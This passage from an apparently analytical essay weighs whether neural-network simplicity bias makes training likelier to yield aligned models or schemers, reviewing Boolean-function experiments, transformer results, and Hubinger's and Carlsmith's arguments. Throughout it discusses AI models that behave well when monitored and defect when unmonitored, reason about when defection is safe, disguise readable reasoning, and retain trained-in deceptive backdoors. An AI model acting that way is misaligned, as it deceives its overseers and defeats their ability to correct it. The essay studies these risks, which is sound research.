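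Each network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, and was then tested on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions ($2^{64}$) fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The network with a spread of 1 usually found a function simpler than the target. The network with a spread of 8 usually found a more complex one. It did much worse than the first network on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

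Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions had about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. This wasn't enough to make a simple function likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the penalty is even slightly weaker, complex functions are more likely overall because there are so many more of them. A simplicity argument about schemers therefore needs estimates of both the strength of the bias and the number of functions of each kind.

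The evidence from images is similar but covers far fewer inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset and drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network. They treated the network's labels for those images as the function, and found that labellings with a lower critical sample ratio were more probable. Mingard and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,000 handwritten digits and 20,000 random draws, and again found that drawing weights from a wider distribution gave more complex functions.

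The researchers could not tabulate a classifier's output for every possible image, so they had to choose a sample. Their sample consists of ordinary photographs and digits, and the critical sample ratio adds only inputs very close to these. Two classifiers that differed only on images quite unlike these would therefore count as the same function.

### Transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers also have a simplicity bias, and that it is stronger than that of LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. In one result, transformers trained on short sequences tended to learn the shortest program that fitted those sequences in RASP, a programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. Researchers could tell this from how the models handled longer sequences. This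 result is closer to the problem of schemers than most of the evidence because the longer sequences were unlike those in training, though the task was the same.

Most work on transformers measures average sensitivity, with tokens in place of digits. This is a weak measure of the switch a schemer needs. Suppose an input has 1,000 binary digits and only three matter, the digit $o$, which indicates monitoring, and the task digits $a$ and $b$. The plain rule, which always outputs $a$, has an average sensitivity of 0.001. The switching rule, which outputs $a$ under monitoring and $b$ otherwise, has an average sensitivity of 0.0015. Both are close to the minimum, so a bias that only penalised high sensitivity would hardly separate them.

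*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) criticises average sensitivity for a related reason. Average sensitivity doesn't fully explain why the output of language models such as GPT-2 and Gemma often depends on just a few of the tokens. The paper instead proposes noise stability, which measures how well the output survives random changes to many tokens at once. This measure also needs outputs on altered inputs, and its ability to detect a schemer depends on whether the alterations ever turn a monitored situation into an unmonitored one.

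The most general recent result concerns transformers with random weights. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, once inputs are long enough, such a transformer has some input on which changing any single bit doesn't affect the output. Functions without such an input have zero prior probability, and Bayesian updating on training data can't raise that probability.

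The theorem is less restrictive in practice than its literal statement. It implies that transformers can't learn FIRST, the function that returns the first digit of the input, but in the paper's experiments they learned it easily enough at practical lengths. Taken literally, the theorem would count against aligned models in the three-bit example. Changing $a$ always changes the output of the plain rule, so the theorem gives that rule probability zero on long inputs. It also gives the switching rule probability zero. It permits the idling rule, which outputs "$a$ and $o$", because when both digits are 0 no single change affects the output.

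A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network away from the true function. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers learned from inputs with random errors. Their bias could keep them at a wrong solution, although some individual models got much closer to the true function than any LSTM did. When the researchers evaluated models on clean inputs instead, both transformers and LSTMs approached the best possible accuracy. The choice of test inputs therefore affected whether the networks appeared to have learned the task.

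| Source | Network | Inputs on which complexity was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Valle Pérez and colleagues | Seven binary inputs, two hidden layers | All 128 |
| Valle Pérez and colleagues | Four-layer convolutional network | 1,000 photographs, with close neighbours |
| Mingard and colleagues, 2019 | Perceptron | All possible binary inputs |
| Mingard and colleagues, 2025 | Seven binary inputs, ten layers | All 128 |
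| Mingard and colleagues, 2025 | Ten-layer network | 1,000 handwritten digits, with close neighbours |
| *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* | Random transformers | All binary inputs of a given length |

### What the prior odds depend on

When two functions both fit the training data, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, $P(f)/P(g)$. One more step shows exactly where any difference comes from. Let $h$ be the table of training outputs that the two functions share, and let $f_R$ and $g_R$ be their outputs on all the remaining inputs. The probability of a whole function is the probability of its training outputs times the probability of its other outputs given those, so

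$$\frac{P(f\mid S)}{P(g\mid S)}=\frac{P(h)\,P(f_R\mid h)}{P(h)\,P(g_R\mid h)}=\frac{P(f_R\mid h)}{P(g_R\mid h)}.$$

The training outputs cancel. What remains is how a random network tends to behave elsewhere, given that it happens to fit the training data.

A perceptron with three inputs is small enough to work this out by hand. As before, the inputs are $o$, $a$ and $b$, and training covers only the four inputs with $o=1$, where the right output is $a$. Let the threshold be zero and the weights be random, as in the 2019 theorem. Only two functions that fit the training data are then possible:

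- The plain rule, which outputs $a$ on every input.
- A loose rule, which outputs $a$ under monitoring and "$a$ or $b$" otherwise.

The perceptron fits the data only if $o$ has a negative weight and $a$ has a positive weight large enough to outweigh it. The weight of $b$ determines which rule the perceptron follows. If $b$'s weight is negative, $a$ must outweigh $o$ and $b$ together, and the perceptron follows the plain rule. If $b$'s weight is positive, it must be no larger in size than the weight of $o$, and the perceptron follows the loose rule.

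If each weight is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1, both rules have a probability of exactly 1/48, so the posterior odds are even. If the weights follow a bell curve instead, the plain rule is about 1.3 times as likely as the loose one. The training data and the two functions are the same in both cases, so the change in the odds comes entirely from the distribution of the weights.

The architecture matters even more. The switching rule also fits the data, but no perceptron can compute it, even with an adjustable threshold. Turning on $o$ must raise the output when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, but lower it when $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, and a single weight on $o$ can't do both. A network with one hidden layer can compute the rule, so a result about which rule perceptrons favour wouldn't carry over to larger networks.

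### The order in which inputs are listed

Lempel-Ziv scores depend on the order of the inputs, as the three-bit example showed. Critics of the Boolean experiments object that listing inputs as binary numbers adds structure, because inputs close together on the list share most of their digits. Valle Pérez and colleagues reply that they expect the order to matter little and that Lempel-Ziv is not special. Label entropy, sensitivity and the length of the shortest Boolean expression also correlate with probability, and they don't depend on the order.

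This reply is good enough for the authors' purpose, which is to show a trend across functions whose probabilities differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. It is less reassuring for a comparison between two particular functions. The three rules from the earlier example can be extended to seven inputs by adding four digits that never matter. Their Lempel-Ziv scores on all 128 inputs are then:

| Order of digits, slowest-changing first | Plain | Switching | Idling |
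|---|---|---|---|
| $o$, $a$, $b$, the other four | 28 | 38.5 | 21 |
| $a$, $b$, the other four, $o$ | 21 | 35 | 24.5 |

If each unit halves the probability, the top row makes the idling rule 128 times as likely as the plain rule, while the bottom row makes the plain rule about 11 times as likely as the idling rule. At most one of these can be right. The weights for all seven inputs come from the same distribution, so relabelling the inputs can't change how often a rule comes up. Both orders favour the plain rule over the switching rule, by factors of more than 1,000 and 16,000, which is some evidence for the aligned side in this toy case.

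The problem is worse for text, because nobody has a natural list of all possible prompts. Several measures agree on columns of 128 digits, but that doesn't show they would agree about a language model. The experiments used small discrete functions for a practical reason, because one can only estimate a probability by counting if the same function comes up more than once.

### Whether training follows the prior

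All of this assumes that training picks functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability. The ideal test would be to draw random weights repeatedly, keep the networks that fit the training data, and compare them with networks trained by SGD. Random draws almost never fit a realistic training set, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) approximated the random sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches an infinitely wide network exactly.

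The task in their main experiment was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images. They sampled a million networks trained by SGD and a million functions from the Gaussian process. They identified each function by its labels on 100 held-out images, which allows about $10^{30}$ different functions.

The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Other networks, other variants of SGD and other data, including film reviews, gave broadly similar results.

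Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD isn't the main source of the bias that lets networks generalise. They also find smaller differences that depend on the variant of SGD and on settings such as the number of examples per step.

This is strong evidence for ordinary classification, but the experiment counts an aligned model and a schemer as the same function if they give the same labels on the 100 held-out examples. Even if SGD always produced one and random sampling always produced the other, the experiment would show perfect agreement between SGD and random sampling.

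Even if the agreement extended to full functions, a factor of ten is a large discrepancy when comparing two of them. If SGD produced one function ten times more often than expected and another ten times less often, the odds between them would be off by a factor of 100, or between six and seven bits.

The earlier test by Valle Pérez and colleagues did distinguish functions by their outputs on every input. They trained the seven-input network on 118 of the 128 inputs, so 1,024 functions fit the training data. Two variants of SGD found these functions about as often as a Gaussian process predicted, with some scatter. But plain SGD failed to fit the data, and the match became much worse when the researchers assumed a smaller spread of weights for the Gaussian process.

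### The case for path dependence

The probability that SGD finds a function depends on how many starting points lead to it, while the probability that random sampling finds it depends on how much of weight space it occupies. Large regions are usually easy to reach, so the two probabilities should often be similar, but they may differ for behaviour that training never tests.

The monitoring digit $o$ is a simple example. Each neuron in the first hidden layer adds up its weighted inputs and an adjustable constant. If $o$ is 1 in every training example, the weight on $o$ and the constant have the same effect on the sum, so plain SGD changes both by the same amount at every step. The difference between them therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. When $o$ is 0, the weight drops out of the sum but the constant stays, so the network's unmonitored behaviour depends on this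 difference. Two runs can therefore agree on every training input but behave differently when unmonitored because their initialisations differed.

The example is artificial, since practitioners often add a penalty that shrinks the weights over time, which would erode the difference. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) addresses the general question by studying inductive bias in terms of how long a network takes to forget its starting weights.

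SGD also seems to add a bias of its own. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of the weights after training was about a tenth of what they had assumed for their Gaussian process. They suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling does. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds to the simplicity bias at initialisation. The fine-tuned copies of BERT that generalised differently also suggest that the path training takes affects how a model generalises.

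Developers usually train a language model to follow their intentions only after it has learned to predict a huge amount of text, so that later stage starts from a network that already has many concepts and habits. The relevant prior would be the distribution of functions near this network, and experiments with random weights don't measure it.

Path dependence matters especially for schemers because the usual stories about them, such as Cotra's about the drug-designing model, describe a sequence of events, which random sampling lacks. Carlsmith points out that if SGD always converged on the simplest goal, it might produce a schemer whose goal is to maximise hydrogen, even if training focused on collecting gold coins and hydrogen never came up. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes.

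Carlsmith also sees a tension between strong simplicity selection and scheming. If SGD will keep simplifying a model's goal, a model with a slightly complicated goal has little reason to game its training, because the goal won't survive anyway. Hubinger answered that such a model might reason that the inductive biases could turn out to favour it, and that it should score well in case they do. Carlsmith doubts this, since a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest would know that SGD doesn't favour it. A simplicity argument for schemers therefore works only if there is enough path dependence for a goal to survive, but not so much that the simplest solution no longer predicts the outcome well.

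### From functions to goals

Experiments on simplicity bias give good reason to expect a network to continue a regular pattern on new inputs of a familiar kind. Valle Pérez and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let $m$ be the number of training examples and $P(U)$ the probability that a random network fits all of them. If training picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average error $\epsilon$ on new examples satisfies

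$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\;\le\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

For a convolutional network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, this gave an upper limit of 13.4% on the error, and the measured error was 2.3%. But $P(U)$ depends only on the training labels, and $\epsilon$ depends only on new examples from the training distribution. The guarantee would therefore still hold if every network that fitted the data were a schemer.

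The results do count against one kind of bad model, which behaves well except on an arbitrary scatter of inputs. Listing many arbitrary exceptions takes thousands of bits, and a bias of the measured kind would make such a function extremely improbable. But a schemer only needs a rule for when to switch to behaving badly, and how complex that rule is depends on what the network already represents. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* suggests that a language model's first layer, which converts tokens into numbers, may let it apply a simplicity bias on top of a mapping of arbitrary complexity. If so, a distinction that is complicated to draw in raw text, such as whether anyone is watching, could be simple for the rest of the network to use.

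A more direct experiment, which would be easy to run, would train the seven-input network only on the 64 inputs with $o=1$ and record its outputs on the other 64, over many random starts and several network sizes. The published Boolean experiments averaged over training sets drawn from all 128 inputs, so both values of every digit usually appeared in training. Withholding one value of $o$ would measure how often SGD extends the plain rule to a value absent from training. A network this small would still have no goal, whereas a schemer has one that gives it a reason to behave differently when $o$ is 0.

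## The view that the difference lies in the length of the internal algorithm

An aligned model and a schemer can give the same outputs in training while running algorithms of different lengths. Complexity measured on those outputs is the same for both models, but if training favours short algorithms, it could still favour one of them.

The outputs do limit how short the algorithms can be. Suppose the aligned model's algorithm takes $L_A$ bits to write down and the schemer's takes $L_S$. Either algorithm will print the shared table of outputs if it runs on a list of the training inputs, so

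$$K(f|_T)\;\le\;\min(L_A,L_S)+c,$$

where $c$ is roughly the number of bits it takes to list those inputs. If the table is complex enough, neither algorithm can be very short. But the limit is the same for both models, and the table gives no information about which algorithm is shorter.

### A world model, a planner and a goal

The argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* begins with an analogy that Hubinger credits to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. In it, God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it carefully. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

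A model like Christ has the developers' goal built in. A model like Luther has a goal that refers to what the developers want, and it uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is. Both are aligned. A model like Pascal is deceptively aligned. It can have any long-term goal, as long as it expects bad behaviour in training to set that goal back.

Hubinger then supposes that every model consists of a world model (its knowledge of how things work), an optimisation procedure that finds ways to achieve a given goal, and the goal itself. The length of the algorithm is roughly the sum of the three:

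$$L = L_{\text{world}} + L_{\text{optimiser}} + L_{\text{goal}}.$$

He assumes that training is demanding enough that any model with a perfect score must understand the world, know what the developers want and be good at planning. All the models therefore need essentially the same world model and the same optimiser. These terms cancel when we compare two models, leaving

$$L_A - L_S = L_{\text{goal},A} - L_{\text{goal},S}.$$

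A model with the developers' goal built in has to contain a full description of that goal. A model that refers to the developers' wishes only needs a description of where to find them, but this has to be accurate enough never to mislead the model in training. Hubinger compares this second model to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees to be its mother. The duckling's rule is short, but it fails if the duckling sees a human first, and a rule that covers such cases is longer. A schemer's goal doesn't have to describe what the developers want, so training can give it the shortest long-term goal available, whether that concerns paperclips, stamps or gold coins. If developers train for something more complicated, the aligned models' goals get longer and the schemer's stays the same length, so Hubinger expects training to favor the schemer eventually.

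He claims only that conclusions from the simplified picture will probably generalise, not that real models divide so neatly. Belrose and Pope doubt that the conclusions will generalise. They argue that keeping a goal separate from the machinery that pursues it is inefficient, because the machinery has to be able to pursue goals the model doesn't have. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. A commenter replied that evolution also shapes whole organisms, and they turned out very modular.

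Belrose and Pope also doubt that we could predict much about a model's behaviour from an explicit goal inside it. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many treatment plans, estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that fools the risk estimate, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't think it would come up with a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. If they are right, the length of a stored goal is a poor guide to the kind of model that training has produced.

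### Extra reasoning and extra weights

Hubinger said at the talk that the schemer needs more computation but not more weights. He was answering someone who suggested that its algorithm should be longer, since it has to pursue its own goal and also work out how to do well in training. The weights stay the same after training, but the network calculates new *activations*, or intermediate results, for every input. The schemer's goal doesn't have to include a stored description of what the developers want, because the schemer can work this out from its world model each time, and the answer then exists only in the activations.

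Ordinary programs often involve the same tradeoff between length and speed. A program for noughts and crosses can store the best move for every position, or it can store only the rules and search for a good move each time. The version that searches is shorter but slower.

A program can run a longer search with the same few lines of code, but a standard network passes each input through a fixed series of layers, and each layer usually has its own weights. Ten extra steps of reasoning therefore need weights to carry them out, unless the network already has suitable machinery. Carlsmith also objects that reasoning about the value of reward, or about when to stop behaving well, could take additional parameters. Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, and that long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to fit into a shallow network.

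Hubinger's answer depends on how much of the existing machinery a schemer can reuse. The decision to behave well in training might add very little to the algorithm's length, since a model that makes plans can already pursue one goal as a means to another. Carlsmith finds this plausible. He is less sure that checking whether it is safe to stop behaving well would add as little, particularly if developers keep testing the model with fake opportunities to misbehave. He compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into attempting one. Sabotaging its developers' work while still under their control would require even more reasoning, but a schemer could choose not to do that.

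A schemer could save computation by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it every time. Carlsmith points out that the stored conclusion might then take up as much space as a goal would. SGD might even keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them more like the program that searches. The network uses the same weights for every word it writes, so it can reason for longer without getting larger. This supports Hubinger's argument, but it also lets developers read some of the reasoning. Hubinger guessed that being readable makes scheming only about two bits harder, because a model could reason about its plans in a way that doesn't look deceptive.

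Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast algorithms would make training less likely to produce schemers, but he doubts that developers can use one in practice. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained translation models of different sizes. The models just large enough to fit the training data exactly did worst on new examples. Hubinger treats the smallest such model as the one that uses the least computation, and concludes that a strong preference for speed would ruin generalisation. But the smallest model also has the fewest weights, so the result could equally be evidence against a preference for algorithms that use few weights, which is Carlsmith's notion of parameter simplicity.

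### Pointing to what the developers want

The comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* contain another objection. A schemer can't give the developers what they want without knowing what that is, so the model must contain that knowledge. An aligned model with the same world model has the same knowledge, and its goal can simply refer to it.

This limits the schemer's advantage. Suppose the schemer finds out what the developers want by a procedure $R$, which uses only its world model and optimiser. The aligned model has the same world model and optimiser, so it can use $R$ too. Its goal can be "do what $R$ finds". If this instruction takes $p$ bits and the schemer's goal takes $g$ bits, the shortest aligned algorithm satisfies

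$$L_A - L_S \;\le\; p-g.$$

The complexity of the developers' goal doesn't appear in this inequality. So Hubinger's claim that schemers' advantage keeps growing as the goal gets more complex fails, unless $p$ grows with that complexity.

Hubinger gives a reason why $p$ might be large. A goal can refer to what the computer records, what a particular person says, or what the head of the company wants. These usually agree, but a model that picks the wrong one will lose points when they differ. A schemer aims at whatever will be rewarded, so it avoids this problem by immediately using anything new it learns about training.

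A model could also be a sycophant rather than a schemer, with "do whatever training rewards" as its final goal. It would adapt just as quickly as a schemer, without needing a long-term goal. Hubinger thinks such a model is unlikely, since the reward signal is usually complicated to specify in terms of the things the model knows about. But a schemer has to identify the same signal, or something close to it, to score well.

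The objection therefore weakens the claim that schemers have the shortest algorithm more than it supports the case for aligned models. A model's knowledge of what gets rewarded may differ from its knowledge of what the developers intend, and a goal that briefly refers to what gets rewarded doesn't make the model aligned. If the two always coincide in training, the outputs can't show which of them the model's goal refers to.

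The world model might be very compact, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, with the developers' wishes emerging from it only after a long calculation. In that case, it would contain no stored concept of those wishes for a goal to refer to. But a schemer would still have to start that calculation and recognise its result, and an aligned model could do the same.

### How large the difference could be

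Carlsmith tries to quantify the schemer's advantage. He prefers parameter simplicity to Hubinger's re-writing simplicity because it doesn't require choosing a programming language and because it is clearer why SGD would select for it. If one part of the algorithm uses fewer weights, the network can use the freed weights for something else and score better. Shorter code helps in this way only if it also means fewer weights.

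He is more doubtful about another reason to expect a preference for simple goals. Patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple patterns makes better predictions. This explains why a network's beliefs about the world should be simple, but not why its goals should be, because there is no true goal for it to discover unless some form of moral realism is true.

Carlsmith's first estimate is for the cost of representing a concept such as honesty from scratch. Take a model with a trillion parameters. Suppose that at most 1% of them represent concepts of this complexity, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes on average at most

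$$\frac{0.01\times 10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 10^{6}$$

parameters. Even if the schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out of its goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative, since an unabridged dictionary contains about 500,000 words.

The schemer wouldn't save even this much, because it needs the concept of honesty in its world model to behave well in training. The relevant difference is the number of extra bits needed to turn a concept already in the world model into a goal. Carlsmith pictures the world model as a numbered database. "Pleasure" might be entry 15, while "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, might be entry 125,355. In binary, these numbers have 4 and 17 digits, so pointing to wabi-sabi takes 13 more bits, however complicated the concept is.

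For an upper estimate, suppose the database has $2^{50}$ entries, or about a million billion. Each entry can have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient labelling needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the concept with the shortest label, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. This estimate overstates the schemer's advantage in simplicity, because a model of that size can hardly have $2^{50}$ concepts. With 500,000 concepts, the labels would need only 19 bits.

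Carlsmith compares this saving with the computation that the schemer's extra reasoning uses. Suppose a model has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it uses ten of them to decide to behave well in training, it has about 0.1% less computation for the task. The simpler goal saved at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably takes up more of the model's resources than the simpler goal frees. He calls the calculation hazy, since a model might do this reasoning in parallel with other work or store the result. Both effects could also be too small to matter compared with choices such as when to stop training.

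These percentages are only reassuring if training responds to the share of the network that an algorithm uses. If every extra bit instead halves a model's probability, a difference of 50 bits makes one model about a million billion times as likely as the other. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger treats simplicity in roughly this way, describing developers as some number of bits "underwater". They might overcome ten bits with a fairly easy method, such as training several models and combining them, while ten thousand could mean redesigning training altogether. He would be surprised if the gap were only one or two bits in either direction. Carlsmith does not assume that probability depends on simplicity like this. Nobody has measured how much the length of a goal affects the probability of a model, so a difference of 50 parameters out of a trillion could be negligible or decisive.

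### The dispute over counting

Hubinger also gives a simpler version of his argument. There is only one Christ, but there are several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals, so training should usually find a Pascal. Carlsmith discusses a similar argument. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will almost always memorise their training data, since far more functions memorise the data and fail elsewhere than generalise, as with the network that learned addition from 992 examples.

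Networks can represent the bad functions, so one can't reject the parallel by claiming otherwise. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit the training data but fail on other examples. These networks scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained normally scored 98.5%, although bad solutions were often nearby in weight space. Wider networks can represent even more bad functions, and they generalise at least as well.

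Hubinger replied that the parallel relies on counting functions, when one has to count programs, because many programs compute the same function. Suppose that a program for a straight line takes 10 bits, while memorising the data takes 20 bits, followed by 30 bits that specify arbitrary answers for other inputs. If we count functions, there is one line and there are $2^{30}$ ways to memorise, about a billion. If we instead count 50-bit strings, $2^{40}$ of them compute the line, because the 40 bits after the line program do nothing, and only $2^{30}$ memorise. Strings that compute the line therefore outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 1,024, which agrees with the fact that networks generalise.

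Hubinger's version of the argument for schemers uses the same method. Let the simplest aligned goal take $a$ bits. Let $l$ be the number of bits needed to give a model some long-term goal, and $b$ the number needed to say which one. If each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the aligned goal has probability $2^{-a}$ and each particular long-term goal has probability $2^{-(l+b)}$. There are $2^b$ long-term goals, so their total probability is

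$$2^b\times 2^{-(l+b)} = 2^{-l}.$$

Schemers are therefore more likely whenever $l<a$, even if every schemer's goal is longer than the aligned one. For example, take $a=30$, $l=20$ and $b=15$. Each long-term goal is 32 times less likely than the aligned goal, but there are 32,768 of them, so together they are 1,024 times as likely as it is. Hubinger expects the simplest long-term goal to be shorter than the aligned goal.

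The calculation is valid, but it allows for many long-term goals and only one aligned goal. A commenter pointed out that a model might do equally well in training with many non-deceptive goals, some of which might be close enough to the intended one to be safe. Hubinger agreed. In the example, 4,096 such goals of 30 bits each would together be four times as likely as all the long-term goals. So the argument requires an estimate of both the number and the length of acceptable goals.

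The two sides also draw opposite conclusions about schemers from the fact that networks succeed without memorising. Belrose and Pope take this to show that counting arguments fail, while Hubinger takes it to show that networks find compact strategies, and deception might be one of them. He says he would worry much less about deception if networks did tend to memorise.

Belrose objected that this reasoning about programs need not apply to neural networks. Hubinger's calculation resembles *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that considers all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. Belrose granted that such a method might produce schemers, but took this as a reason not to use it as a model of real training. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* tentatively defends the comparison. It suggests that a network can act roughly like a small general-purpose computer,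 with the settings of its weights serving as programs. Simpler hypotheses would then correspond to a much larger share of the settings.

Some mathematical work supports this comparison. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an upper limit on the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks, and the limit also holds for inputs outside the training distribution. But real training uses SGD rather than Bayesian learning, and a limit on error doesn't settle whether a schemer's algorithm is shorter than an aligned model's.

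Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but asked whether Hubinger had avoided it. Turner argued that if one counts weight settings, it makes no sense to say that there is only one Christ, because many settings give a network the same behaviour. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for a talk. Turner then asked how anyone could count weight settings at all, since Hubinger had written that he would be happy to do so, but that "I don't think we understand it well enough to do so effectively". Hubinger instead relies on theoretical preferences that are easier to reason about, such as a preference for small circuits.

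This seems to me the most serious problem with the counting argument. Belrose added that a correct version would use the actual distribution of starting weights in training, and would then no longer be a counting argument. As the three-input perceptron showed, changing that distribution can change the odds between two rules. A correct version would therefore estimate the same kind of prior odds as the Bayesian analysis, but with weight settings grouped by algorithm instead of by function.

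Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope with a weaker argument that doesn't rely on an exact count. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate out, it seems reasonable to give Chinese food a substantial probability. Learning that he once played golf, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, wouldn't change that much. Likewise, the failure of counting arguments about memorisation may show little about schemers unless the same preference explains both. SGD might prefer models that behave similarly in training and testing, but that wouldn't clearly count against schemers, which pursue the same goal in both. Carlsmith's argument is a fair reason not to dismiss schemers, but it isn't a reason to think their algorithms are shorter.

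### Evidence about functions and evidence about algorithms

The experiments on simplicity bias can't show whether training favours shorter internal algorithms, because they measured outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues recorded a network's answers to all 128 inputs, but they still counted two networks with the same answers as one function. A function's probability is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it, whichever algorithm they use, so a strong bias towards simple functions doesn't imply a bias towards short algorithms.

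The two biases could even conflict. If a schemer's algorithm were short but its outputs changed abruptly between training and deployment, a bias against sensitive functions would count against it, even if its goal were the shortest available.

Belrose and Pope's parody of the simplicity argument has the same ambiguity. In the parody, simplicity should favour memorising, because a network that memorises could give a constant answer to every new input, which is simpler than answering correctly. Carlsmith replied that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function. In the three-bit example, the idling rule was simpler than the plain rule on some measures of outputs but had a longer expression. The parody therefore works against simplicity arguments based on some measures of outputs, but not obviously against those based on the length of an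 algorithm.

Hubinger cited one experiment on deceptive reasoning itself. He and his colleagues had trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and in some cases to reason deceptively before answering. Later safety training removed this behavior from small models but not from large ones. If deceptive reasoning put a model at a large disadvantage in training, one might have expected safety training to remove it from the large models too. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the reasoning in deliberately, and that reasoning that arose from a model's own goal might respond differently. Hubinger accepted that "disprove" had been too strong a word, but still considered the results the best evidence available at the time. They are evidence about whether deception persists once a model has it, not about whether training would produce a schemer because its algorithm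 is short.

A direct test would take the weight settings that fit the training data and compare the shares that implement each algorithm. This requires ways to measure parameter volume and to recognise a schemer's algorithm inside a network. Without both, the view remains possible but unsupported. It is also unclear which algorithm is longer, since the schemer's extra reasoning may need more weights than its simpler goal saves.

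## Measuring the complexity of a network's internals

Researchers can estimate the internal complexity of a trained network and can sometimes find behaviour deliberately hidden in it. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of the internal complexity of an aligned and a deceptive language model, so nobody has tested whether training favours one because its algorithm is shorter. The available measures also depend on a chosen set of inputs, so they share part of the problem with output-based measures.

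### The same answers from different algorithms

Networks that give the same answers can use different algorithms, even for simple arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions, just as adding three hours to 10 o'clock gives 1 o'clock on a dial with 12. The networks learned different methods from the same training data, depending on small changes to their architecture and starting weights.

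The method the paper calls the Clock turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. To add angles this way, a network has to multiply features of one number by features of the other. A standard transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input.

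With attention held constant, the network learned another method, the Pizza. It places both numbers on the dial and takes their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, the midpoint of 12 and 1 is near the rim and the midpoint of 10 and 3 is near the centre, but both lie on the line for 1. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

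This fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the dial, but the sums are 8 and 10. A dial with 59 positions has no exact opposites, but near-opposites are still hard, so the network combines several dials, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers left it only one dial, it was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% when they left it three.

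To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues compared how an answer's score responds to small changes in the internal representation of each number. The Pizza treats the two numbers alike, and the responses had an average similarity of 99%. In the Clock network it was 33%. This test requires access to the network's internals, but the scores alone also give the method away. For a candidate answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$, they are roughly

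$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\bigl|\cos\bigl(w(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the dial. Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the Pizza's score shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides. The networks therefore tie on measures of their chosen answers, but not on measures that use the scores.

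Whether these are two algorithms depends on the level of description. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders, and differ only in the details. Comparing the lengths of two models' algorithms also requires choosing a level, and a difference at one level can disappear at another.

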